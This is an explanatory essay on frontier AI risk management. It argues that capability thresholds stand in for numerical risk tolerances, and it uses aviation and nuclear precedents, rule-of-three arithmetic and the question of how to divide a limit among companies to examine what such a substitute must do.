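# Capability thresholds as substitutes for numerical risk tolerances in frontier AI

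## Risk tolerances, capability thresholds and the missing failure data

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds. For example, a company may promise not to release a model that could walk an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen unless particular protections are in place. Aviation and nuclear regulators instead set a numerical risk tolerance, which is a limit on how often a disaster may happen, and ask for evidence that the aircraft or power station stays under it. AI has no record of catastrophes from which anyone could estimate such a frequency, so developers use capability thresholds in place of the number. Whether this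 substitution is reasonable depends partly on how aviation and nuclear engineers set their own numbers, which they also did not derive by counting disasters.

### Risk, and ways to limit it

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) define risk as the probability and severity of harm to people, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards. They prefer this to the broader definition in ISO 31000, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad. The narrower definition is surely better for catastrophes, because the broader one puts a late product launch and an epidemic in the same category.

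A risk tolerance sets the maximum acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity over a given period. A hypothetical tolerance for AI would require the chance that a model contributes to an attack killing a thousand people to stay below one in a million per year. Some organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, call this a "risk threshold".

A capability threshold is a predefined level of model ability at which specified safeguards become necessary or an activity must stop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. The example does not mention likelihood. Somebody still has to judge whether a model with this ability and these safeguards is safe enough, and that judgement implies a risk tolerance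 even if nobody writes it down.

A compute threshold is simpler than a risk tolerance or a capability threshold. It limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu urges the European Commission to explore thresholds that also take capability into account.

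The Forum compares the three by how easily they can be measured and how closely they track harm, and finds that the easier ones to measure track harm less closely. Developers can easily calculate training compute, and more compute has so far been associated with greater capability. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, so a compute limit may miss small dangerous models while requiring evaluators to examine many large harmless ones. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter. Experts surveyed for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how big a role compute should have. Some liked that outsiders can verify it, and others thought developers could game it, but they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

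Risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm but are the hardest to apply. According to the Forum, this is because AI lacks historical data, may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and causes harm through a society that is difficult to model. The Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, but concedes that measuring an ability in a laboratory leaves out how people will use the system after release. A model's risk also depends on how many people use it and whether they have been vetted.

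### What a numerical tolerance looks like

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failures by their effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aircraft, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The regulation requires every such condition to be "extremely improbable", which the guidance defines as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The limits are looser for less severe failures: one in ten million for a hazardous failure, one in a hundred thousand for a major one, and one in a thousand for a minor one.

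People often shorten the top figure to "one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours", as if it covered the whole aircraft. It covers one failure condition. The figure goes back to Concorde, whose British regulators wanted all the catastrophic failure conditions together to stay below one in ten million per flight hour. Analysing every hazard to prove a combined total looked impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

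10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The FAA's probability limit for catastrophic aircraft system failures rests on a round-number guess about how many kinds of failure could kill everyone on board. The FAA has kept the limit because service experience with it has been acceptable, and says its probability values are not goals or expectations for accident rates.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses two risk boundaries where the FAA uses one. A risk is unacceptable above the upper boundary and broadly acceptable below the lower one. For a member of the public, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) set the boundaries at a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death per year. Workers have the same lower boundary and a looser upper one, 1 in 1,000. Risks between the boundaries are tolerable, but the main constraint on them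 is the operator's legal duty to reduce them as low as is reasonably practicable, whatever their current level.

Those are risks to one person. For AI, the closer comparison is ONR's measure for accidents that kill 100 or more people. Its boundaries for a whole site are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year.

Neither regulator relies on the number alone. The FAA will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and it does not allow any single failure, however rare, to cause a catastrophe. ONR's framework has no legal status and exists to help inspectors decide where to look. The 2026 principles are a consultation draft meant to replace ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020) by the end of the year, and they use the term "risk indicators" instead of "numerical targets". ONR (2026) explains in its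 consultation document that inspectors use the lower boundary to judge where to stop their scrutiny and that it is not a target for operators. ONR also plans to revise the framework once a government panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk has reported.

### What a clean record can show

If an AI developer adopted a numerical risk tolerance, the obvious way to show compliance would be to point out that its models have been in service for years without a catastrophe. A short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

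Let p be the probability of a catastrophe in one trial, and let the trials be independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a catastrophe is then

(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line for "surprising" at 5%, so the largest p that fits comfortably with a clean record solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence

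p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n when no events occur in n independent trials. If the true rate were higher, the probability of at least one event would be 95% or more. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but n trials without an event are too few to distinguish zero from 3/n.

A model-year is one model in service for one year. If each model-year counts as a trial, thirty without a catastrophe give a 95% upper bound on the rate of 3/30, or about 10% a year (9.5% by the exact formula). That record does not exclude a rate of about one catastrophe every ten model-years, far above what any regulator would accept. Showing that the rate is no more than one in a million a year would take three million model-years without a catastrophe, or thirty thousand years with a hundred frontier models in service at any time.

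| Limit | Record with no event that would demonstrate it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 per model-year | 30 model-years |
| 1 in 10,000 per model-year | 30,000 model-years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 per model-year | 3 million model-years |
| 1 in 100,000 per nuclear site per year | 300,000 site-years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |

Counting conversations instead of model-years gives the same bound on the yearly rate of catastrophes. If a popular model holds a billion conversations in a year without a catastrophe, the rule of three bounds the rate at three in a billion per conversation. At that rate, one would expect three catastrophes if the model held another billion conversations the next year. Treating the first year as a single clean trial gives the same bound, 3/1, or three catastrophes per year.

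The derivation also assumes that p is the same for every trial, which is a worse problem than the size of n. There is no reason to assume this for AI, because developers replace their models every few months, and the users, connected tools and safeguards change too. If twenty-nine of the thirty clean model-years came from models too weak to help anybody build a weapon, and one came from a model that could, the twenty-nine would provide no evidence about the thirtieth. Those weaker models would have had a clean record under any safeguards or none. That leaves one trial, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%.

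A capability threshold is meant to mark the point at which a model becomes able to contribute to a new kind of harm. Earlier models lacked that ability, so a developer who reaches the threshold has almost no track record to use as evidence about that harm.

### How engineers get numbers that nobody could count

Aircraft makers face the same problem. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour from operating experience would require three billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to log that many, and the FAA requires the evidence before the aircraft carry passengers. No one has ever established such a low rate by counting crashes, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts.

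The tool for this is the fault tree. The analyst puts the disaster at the top, say the loss of all hydraulic pressure, and works downward to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Where several things must all go wrong, their probabilities multiply. Where any one of several would be enough, they add (near enough, when all are small). The FAA gives the numbers for a simple case in which a catastrophe needs two failures and one of them can stay hidden for many flights. Think of a dead backup pump that nobody has noticed, and a main pump that then fails in the air. If the backup is dead no more than one-thousandth of the time, the main pump may fail once per million flight hours:

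10^-3 × 10^-6 = 10^-9 per flight hour

A main pump ten times less reliable would pass too, provided that the hidden failure were ten times rarer.

The rule of three still applies, but to the pump. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per million hours takes three million hours without a failure, which the imaginary fleet of a thousand aircraft logs in a year. Multiplying probabilities has therefore cut the waiting time by a factor of a thousand. Parts also fail often enough, on test benches and in other aircraft, that engineers can count actual failures.

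Event trees run the other way, starting with an initiating event and branching at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear plant loses its outside power once in ten years, the emergency generators then fail to start one time in a thousand, and the last-resort cooling fails one time in a hundred. The branch on which everything fails has a frequency of one in a million per year. Fault trees for the generators and the cooling system provide the failure probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how nuclear engineers quantify the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and use the result to decide where to add protection. ONR regards this kind of analysis as necessary for a complex plant, and the US nuclear safety goals also rely on it.

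Multiplying failure rates this way assumes that the failures are independent. If a single leak or fire disables both pumps once in ten million flight hours, the real rate of catastrophe is a hundred times the calculated one, because the product of the two pump rates leaves out shared causes. The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of these causes, including which pieces of equipment sit next to each other in the fuselage and which maintenance mistakes could affect both.

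The FAA acknowledges other limits to the method. Data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, so the limit is worded as "on the order of", and a catastrophic failure condition estimated at three in a billion can still pass. Assigning probabilities to mistakes by pilots and mechanics is not yet feasible. When systems are too complex to test exhaustively, as much software is, manufacturers may rely on disciplined development methods to keep errors out. For emergency exits and evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a probability, because evacuations can arise in too many ways. So in parts of aviation, too, no credible number exists and the regulator asks for something it can check. A capability threshold paired with fixed safeguards is less foreign to aviation regulation than the billion-hour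 figure makes it seem.

In an airliner, the exceptions sit among parts with known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. Wisakanto and colleagues compare it with a power grid, where an analyst can draw the generators, lines, transformers and breakers, look up or model how often each fails, and combine the rates mathematically. Nobody can do this with the internals of a modern AI model, despite serious efforts by the researchers who study them. A model is made of billions of numerical weights set during training, and a single weight has no failure rate because it does not fail.

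Their second argument may be the deeper one. An event tree lists only the paths that the analyst thought of, but an AI system, unlike a pump, can add paths itself. It may find a way of meeting its objective that its designers never anticipated, and fine-tuning or a new release can change its behaviour after the analysis is complete.

For an AI model to contribute to a biological attack, somebody must want to carry it out, get past the model's safeguards, receive good enough help, obtain materials and avoid arrest. Estimates of AI risk are possible because an analyst can draw these steps as an event tree, and some of them produce data. For example, testers can send a safeguard many thousands of forbidden requests and count how many get through. But most of the steps are deliberate human actions. The FAA will not put a number on even the errors of trained pilots who are trying to follow procedure,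 and attackers are trying to defeat the safeguards. The steps are also not independent, since a person skilled enough to defeat the safeguards is probably also better than average at the laboratory work. The resulting probability will therefore depend heavily on judgement. It may still be useful, as probabilities not based on observed frequencies often are, but it will not be as well supported as a pump's failure rate.

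### The Seoul commitments

Governments and companies ran into this difficulty when they tried to write a common rule. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and South Korean governments published together. More organisations had joined by February 2025. Signatories promise to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They may define these thresholds by the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context or other relevant factors. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU declared that they also intended to define such thresholds.

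A company can therefore keep its promise without stating a probability, and capability thresholds have become the usual choice. The Frontier Model Forum reports that safety frameworks use them more than any other kind of threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also lists them first in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

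Fewer companies would probably have signed without this freedom, and given the arithmetic above, no signatory could have shown from its record that it met a compulsory number. But one company may define its threshold as a capability and another as an estimated risk, and an outsider has no direct way to tell which is stricter. The problem came up again at the AI Action Summit, the follow-up to Seoul. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that several participants there said it was difficult to translate between risk thresholds and capability thresholds, and that uncertainty about how to model the risks in between had led developers to set their thresholds in quite different ways.

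## What a substitute limit must do: the example of nuclear safety goals

US nuclear regulators have already done the kind of translation that participants at the AI Action Summit found difficult. They started with a limit on deaths, which was awkward to apply to individual plants, and worked out how rare two kinds of reactor accident must be to keep deaths within it. The accident limits are surrogates, meaning that they restrict something measurable instead of the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites these regulators as a precedent when it advises AI companies to settle on a tolerable level of risk and use it to help set capability thresholds.

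### The health objectives

Until 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed reactors without stating how much risk it was accepting. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for estimating that risk until a 1975 study provided one. Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and shortly afterwards the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended numerical goals. The Commission adopted a final policy in 1986, after two drafts and a two-year trial.

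The policy first sets two goals in words: nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to, or lower than, that of other ways of generating electricity. Two quantitative health objectives then put numbers on these goals. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The Commission thought 0.1% low enough that people living or working nearby would have no special concern, though it added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

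Turning these percentages into tolerances takes background death rates. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, goes through the NRC's arithmetic. The agency put Americans' yearly risk of accidental death at 5 in 10,000, about half of it from motor vehicles, and their yearly risk of dying of cancer at 2 in 1,000:

Prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-7 per year

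Cancer death: 0.001 × 2 × 10^-3 = 2 × 10^-6 per year

The tolerances are therefore 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. By 2022 the background rate of accidental death had risen to 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses, and the rate of cancer death had fallen to 1.4 in 1,000. Read literally, the policy would now allow a reactor to impose a higher risk of sudden death on its neighbours because more Americans die of overdoses. White doubts that overdoses belong in the comparison, and the old figures are still the usual benchmarks.

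### From health objectives to reactor limits

To check a plant against these objectives, an analyst has to estimate how often an accident damages the reactor core, how much radioactive material then escapes, where the wind takes it, how quickly residents leave and how many of them die. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, describes this as more complex and resource-intensive than estimating only how often reactor accidents happen. The NRC's advisory committee concluded in 1996 that it was impractical to rely routinely on the health objectives alone at individual plants.

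The agency therefore works with the frequencies of two events earlier in the chain, core damage and a large early release. Core damage means the reactor loses reliable cooling and its fuel is severely damaged. A large early release means a lot of radioactive material escapes from the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, before people nearby can evacuate. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC drafted in 1997 for judging changes to licensed plants, has a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. If a plant is above either figure, the NRC expects its owner to propose only changes that reduce that frequency or leave it unchanged.

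A single probability connects each frequency to a health objective. Call it q, the chance that a given neighbour dies if the accident happens. If such accidents occur with frequency f, the neighbour's yearly risk is f × q, so the highest frequency compatible with an objective T is

f = T ÷ q

NRC staff took q from a detailed risk study of one plant, Surry in Virginia, using a worst-case release for each kind of death. White reconstructs the derivation, which comes from an appendix to the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007), an outline of how the agency might license future reactors.

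| | Prompt death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Health objective, T | 5 × 10^-7 per year | 2 × 10^-6 per year |
| Accident that the surrogate limits | Large early release | Core damage |
| Chance of death given the accident, q | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| T ÷ q | 1.67 × 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| Guideline after rounding down | 10^-5 per reactor-year | 10^-4 per reactor-year |

For the cancer figure, the staff made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the containment fails every time the core is damaged. Even so, the core damage guideline alone would not be enough to meet both objectives. If every core damage accident led to a large early release, a plant at the guideline would impose a prompt-death risk of 10^-4 × 0.03, or 3 in a million per year, which is six times the objective. The early-release guideline brings the risk below the objective. A plant exactly at both guidelines needs a containment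 that prevents a large early release in nine out of ten core damage accidents.

White objects that the derivation treats one accident as if it dominated the risk. The release behind the 0.03 accounts for only 8% of Surry's prompt-death risk, and the one behind the 0.004 for about 0.2% of its cancer risk. But this makes the guidelines cautious, because multiplying the frequency of all releases by the largest q can only overstate their combined risk. The average q for prompt death across the main releases White lists, weighted by frequency, is about 0.011, roughly a third of the value in the table. One of these releases has a q of 0.034, slightly higher than the staff used, but using it would lower the quotient only to 1.47 × 10^-5, which still rounds down to the same guideline. Reliance on a single plant is the more serious weakness, since another site could have different weather or slower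 evacuation.

The core damage figure also predates its derivation from the cancer objective. The advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 in 1980. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, backed the same number in 1981, arguing that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would then happen about once in several decades across the expected number of reactors. The later calculation therefore only showed that an existing number was strict enough. The early-release guideline is closer to a derived limit, because the staff chose it in 1997 as the frequency that existing risk studies indicated was necessary to meet the prompt-death objective.

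### What makes the substitution valid

These surrogates work because of two facts about conventional reactors. First, leaving aside spent fuel in storage, a reactor accident can hardly expose the public to lethal radiation without damaging the core and then releasing material past the containment, and the NRC limits both events. Second, the chance of death given one of those events, q, has a known upper bound that leaves the guidelines some room to spare. The early-release guideline meets its objective as long as q is at most 0.05, and the core damage guideline does so as long as q is at most 0.02.

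The surrogate must also be possible to estimate. Engineers can calculate a core damage frequency with fault and event trees, without predicting the weather on the day of the accident. Finally, someone has to recheck the link when designs change, because q is specific to a kind of reactor and its setting. The Commission accepted this in 1990, when it allowed different subsidiary limits for different classes of reactor because some designs might rely on something other than a conventional containment.

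The Commission abandoned one surrogate that lacked a sound link to the objective. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define a large release, and staff spent years looking for a definition. The advisory committee had asked that any subordinate limit be simpler than the objective above it, be consistent with that objective, and not be so strict that it amounted to a new policy. In 1993 the staff reported that any definition, combined with the one-in-a-million figure, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission ended the search.

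A surrogate that is far too strict is a problem even in a safety rule, because it replaces the agreed tolerance with one that nobody chose. A capability threshold could have this effect by blocking models whose risk is well within the tolerance.

### Where the nuclear limits fall short

Both guidelines apply to a single reactor, while the health objectives apply to the risk to a person, who may live near several. With q at 0.03, a reactor at the early-release guideline gives a neighbour a risk of prompt death of 3 in 10 million per year. Two such reactors give 6 in 10 million, which exceeds the objective although each reactor meets the guideline. A per-reactor frequency also does not capture an earthquake or flood that damages several reactors at once, as happened at Fukushima Dai-ichi in 2011. The problem is probably modest in practice, because reactors can be much safer than the guidelines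 require. White's figures for one Surry reactor add up to a prompt-death risk of about 1.6 in 100 million per year, a thirtieth of the objective. Industry guidance for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, applies the health objectives per plant-year and adds up the risk from all the accidents considered in the design.

Core damage is a natural measure for reactors whose solid fuel sits in cooling water, but it does not suit some proposed reactors, whose fuel is already molten. The NRC's 2007 study described the usual terms as "not especially helpful" for some future designs. Risk estimates for new designs are also weaker. A reactor that relies on natural physical processes instead of pumps may have a very simple fault tree and an apparently tiny accident frequency, while the real danger lies in situations its designers did not expect.

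The 2007 study dealt with this by returning to the health objectives and using them as the safety level for new designs. NRC staff later drafted a rule that would have required applicants to show directly that they met the objectives. White recounts that the Commissioners rejected that requirement and that one of them voted to let applicants define and justify their own measure of risk.

Deliberate attacks are a bigger omission. The Commission left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and the 2007 study still described estimating it as very difficult. This limits how much the nuclear example can support AI thresholds, many of which concern people who intend to cause harm.

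The quality of a plant's day-to-day operation is also missing. In 1987 the advisory committee wanted a separate limit for it. The Commissioners agreed it was vital to safety but did not think anyone could quantify it in the same way.

Other harms have no surrogate limit because the NRC has set no tolerance for them. The health objectives are defined in terms of deaths, so an accident that contaminated a large area after a successful evacuation might barely count against them. NRC staff raised the issue of land contamination in 1997, 2000 and 2012, but the Commission has not added a safety goal for it.

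### The general form for an AI model

The NRC replaced one frequency with another, so a single multiplication converts the surrogate back into the risk. A capability threshold contains no frequency, so estimating the risk also requires a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. The risk model must include the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the resulting damage.

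Let R(c, m, e) be the resulting probability per year of a specified harm. Here c is the AI model's capability and m is the set of safeguards, or mitigations, around it. The environment e covers everything else that affects the outcome, such as the number and skill of potential attackers, the controls on dangerous materials and society's ability to respond. If T is the risk tolerance, the developer needs

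R(c, m, e) ≤ T

The capability threshold is then the highest capability that satisfies this for a given m and e:

c* = max { c : R(c, m, e) ≤ T }

The formula simplifies by treating capability as one number. Skill at biology and skill at hacking lead to different harms, so a developer would need a separate threshold for each kind of skill. The formula also assumes that risk does not fall as capability rises. If it did, a model below c* could exceed the tolerance. The assumption is plausible but not certain, since a more capable model might, for example, be better at recognising a malicious request.

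The threshold stands for T only while m and e hold. The nuclear numbers illustrate this, because q depends on how fast people can leave. Suppose that new housing clogs the only road out of town and q for an early release rises from 0.03 to 0.06. A reactor exactly at the guideline now imposes a risk of

10^-5 × 0.06 = 6 × 10^-7 per year

This is above the objective of 5 × 10^-7, and nothing about the reactor has changed.

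A developer that derives c* under safeguards m₀ and environment e₀ has shown only that R(c*, m₀, e₀) ≤ T. If somebody publishes a reliable way around the safeguards, or companies that synthesise DNA stop screening their orders, a model at c* may exceed the tolerance even though its test scores have not changed. Stronger safeguards allow a higher threshold. This is why a framework with several levels of protection can let a model that reaches the first threshold go ahead if the developer moves from m₀ to a stronger set, m₁, for which c* is higher.

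*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against applying such a formula mechanically. It recommends using a risk tolerance to inform the choice of capability threshold, but not to determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. In 1990 the NRC likewise judged its own estimates, which were much better supported, too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and it kept the numerical objectives as guidance.

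### The nuclear conditions applied to AI

A capability threshold can limit a harm only if the harm depends on the capability. Within a single scenario it does so almost by definition, since a model that cannot guide an amateur through making a pathogen cannot cause an attack by doing so. But the threshold covers only the routes to harm that somebody has listed. A model that fails a test of pathogen design might still help an attacker repair laboratory equipment, and two models below the threshold might together provide help that neither could alone. A reactor's containment is a physical barrier against a release, whatever started the accident, and AI developers have no obvious equivalent.

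Putting an upper bound on the harm is even harder. The chance that a given neighbour dies in a reactor accident cannot exceed 1, and distance and evacuation keep it far lower. The yearly risk from an AI model, however, depends on the number of attempted attacks and the chance that each succeeds. One model can assist many attackers at once, and if the developer has published its weights, attackers can keep using it indefinitely. Any bound must therefore come from the safeguards and the environment, such as limits on who gets access.

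Of the conditions for a substitute limit, capability thresholds best meet ease of estimation. A developer can test a model before release, while nobody can observe a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year at a single reactor. But the developer usually measures a score on questions or simulated tasks, which is a surrogate for the ability to help with a real attack. The score must track that ability, and it can fail to do so if, for example, better prompting or extra tools bring out skills that the test missed.

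The link between capability and risk also needs rechecking, and AI developers have much less time for this than the NRC did because their models come only months apart. The NRC could take from 1986 to 1997 to settle on its early-release guideline because the reactors it covered were already built and changed slowly. An AI model's safeguards or environment may change even between releases, so it would be a mistake to wait for the next model before rechecking. NRC staff also had a written tolerance to return to when core damage turned out to be a poor measure for new designs. A developer that has never stated its risk tolerance, T, may notice that its safeguards have weakened, but it cannot calculate how far to lower the threshold.

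## Writing a risk tolerance in numbers

Anyone choosing a value for T must first decide what event it is the probability of. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the form of a tolerance with a limit of a 10% chance per year that a large language model (LLM) enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. This example specifies a harm, a probability and a period, but two companies could both adopt it and accept very different amounts of risk.

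### What the limit counts

Damage to critical infrastructure could mean a water company losing its billing system for a day or a country losing electricity for a month. Campos and colleagues would prefer a number for severity too, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. For now they accept a scenario described in words, because severity is often hard to quantify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that regulators and companies may want to start with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but should not neglect disinformation or social disruption just because they lack good measures yet.

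A tolerance can also limit an event that comes before the harm, as the NRC's core damage guideline does. For AI, the event might be a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Limiting an earlier event makes estimation easier, but whoever sets the limit still has to consider the deaths that could follow to decide how rare the event should be.

Multiplying probability by severity causes a different problem. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm. By that measure, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people is equal to a 1 in a million chance of killing a million, because both average one death a year. Many people would consider the second worse, and some regulators agree. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is

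10^-5 ÷ N² per year

An accident with ten deaths (N = 1) is allowed once in 100,000 years, and one with 1,000 deaths (N = 100) once in a billion years. A limit on expected deaths would allow the larger accident once in 10 million years, a hundred times as often.

The period matters too. If the years are independent, a 10% chance per year becomes a 65% chance over ten years (1 − 0.9^10). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests twelve months for AI, to match the business cycle, but points out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A model could therefore help with an attack that happens after the period its developer assessed. Developers could instead count all the harm that a year of deployment eventually causes, although that is harder to forecast.

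The territory a risk tolerance should cover is simpler to decide. The NRC's health objectives protect people who live within a few miles of a reactor, but a tolerance for AI probably has to cover harm anywhere, because AI companies sell their services worldwide and a cyberattack can hit any connected system.

The word "enables" in the sample also needs a definition. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. This test is too broad for AI, because a widely used model contributes a little to a vast number of events. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore suggests a tolerance could cover only first-order effects, which would include an attack by a malicious user but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

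The test can also be too narrow. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, give the example of a worker who falls ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts still hold every owner liable. A risk tolerance for AI needs a similar rule for cases where an attacker could have got the same help from several models.

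"An LLM" is ambiguous too, since it could mean each model or all of them together. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the aggregate risk society is willing to accept from AI systems, so they presumably mean all of them. If twenty models each had an independent 10% chance of enabling such damage in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 88%.

### Dividing a limit among companies and scenarios

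A company cannot apply an industry-wide limit until it knows its own share. Rocket launches provide a simple example of the arithmetic, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes. US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and the pressure wave from a blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which simplified licensing and left the total about the same:

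3 × 30 × 10^-6 = 9 × 10^-5 ≈ 10^-4

The single limit gives launch companies more freedom. A rocket with a debris risk of 50 in a million and almost no other risk passes the new rule. It would have failed the old one, although it is safer overall than a rocket exactly at all three old limits.

Now take an invented limit for AI: a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 per year that frontier models contribute to an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Five companies share it equally, and each divides its part equally among four scenarios, namely a biological attack, a chemical attack, a cyberattack on infrastructure and loss of control over a model. Each company's limit for each scenario is then

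10^-4 ÷ (5 × 4) = 5 × 10^-6 per year

This division keeps the total risk within the limit even if the risks are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But it covers only events that belong to some company's share. An attack that requires combining two companies' models may be missing from both companies' estimates. A regulator could hold back a fifth of the limit for such cases and for scenarios that nobody listed.

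| Share of the invented limit | Maximum probability per year |
|---|---|
| Whole industry | 1 in 10,000 |
| One of five companies | 1 in 50,000 |
| One scenario at one company | 1 in 200,000 |
| One scenario at one company, with a fifth held back | 1 in 250,000 |

*CENTRY* goes further down and proposes a limit for each component of an AI system.

Equal shares are easy to calculate but hard to defend. A company with a few customers would receive as large a share as the market leader, and a company whose models lack biological knowledge would leave part of its share for that scenario unused while a rival had used all of its own. If a sixth company entered the market, somebody with authority over all six would have to decide whether to cut each share to 1 in 60,000 or let the industry's total rise to 1.2 in 10,000.

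### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of a harm, while marginal risk is the part that a model adds to some baseline. People carried out cyberattacks long before LLMs existed, so a limit on the absolute risk of cyberattacks might already be exceeded before a company trains a model. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* usually favors limiting marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, provided the limit is an absolute increase and not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

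Williams and colleagues add that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because an evaluator can make a useful comparison without knowing the absolute probability of a catastrophe. But loss of control over an AI model has no baseline to compare against, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes, so the whole risk counts as added risk.

The most contentious part of assessing marginal risk is choosing the baseline. A company might compare its model with a world without modern AI, with its own previous model or with models its rivals have already released. The last option has some logic. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models whose weights anyone can download, argues that such a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. When Williams and colleagues reviewed company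 frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with competitors' models.

The trouble is that each release becomes part of the next company's baseline. Suppose that the yearly chance of some catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 before AI, and that each new model may raise the current risk by up to 10%. After 24 releases that use the full allowance, the risk is

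10^-4 × 1.1^24 ≈ 10^-3 per year

The risk is now about ten times what it was, even though every company has complied. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce this kind of exponential growth. With a fixed allowance of 1 in 100,000 per release, the risk would still rise, but more slowly, reaching 3.4 in 10,000 after 24 releases.

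A company that uses rivals' models as its baseline also adopts those rivals' attitude to risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes Microsoft for this, since its assessments take account of open-weight models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify their baseline, and recommends that they state whether it includes existing AI models.

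Even a single comparison with a rival can go wrong. A company may not know how capable the rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues argue that when a company lowers its safeguards to match a rival's, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, are likely to grow with the number of people exposed, whatever rivals do.

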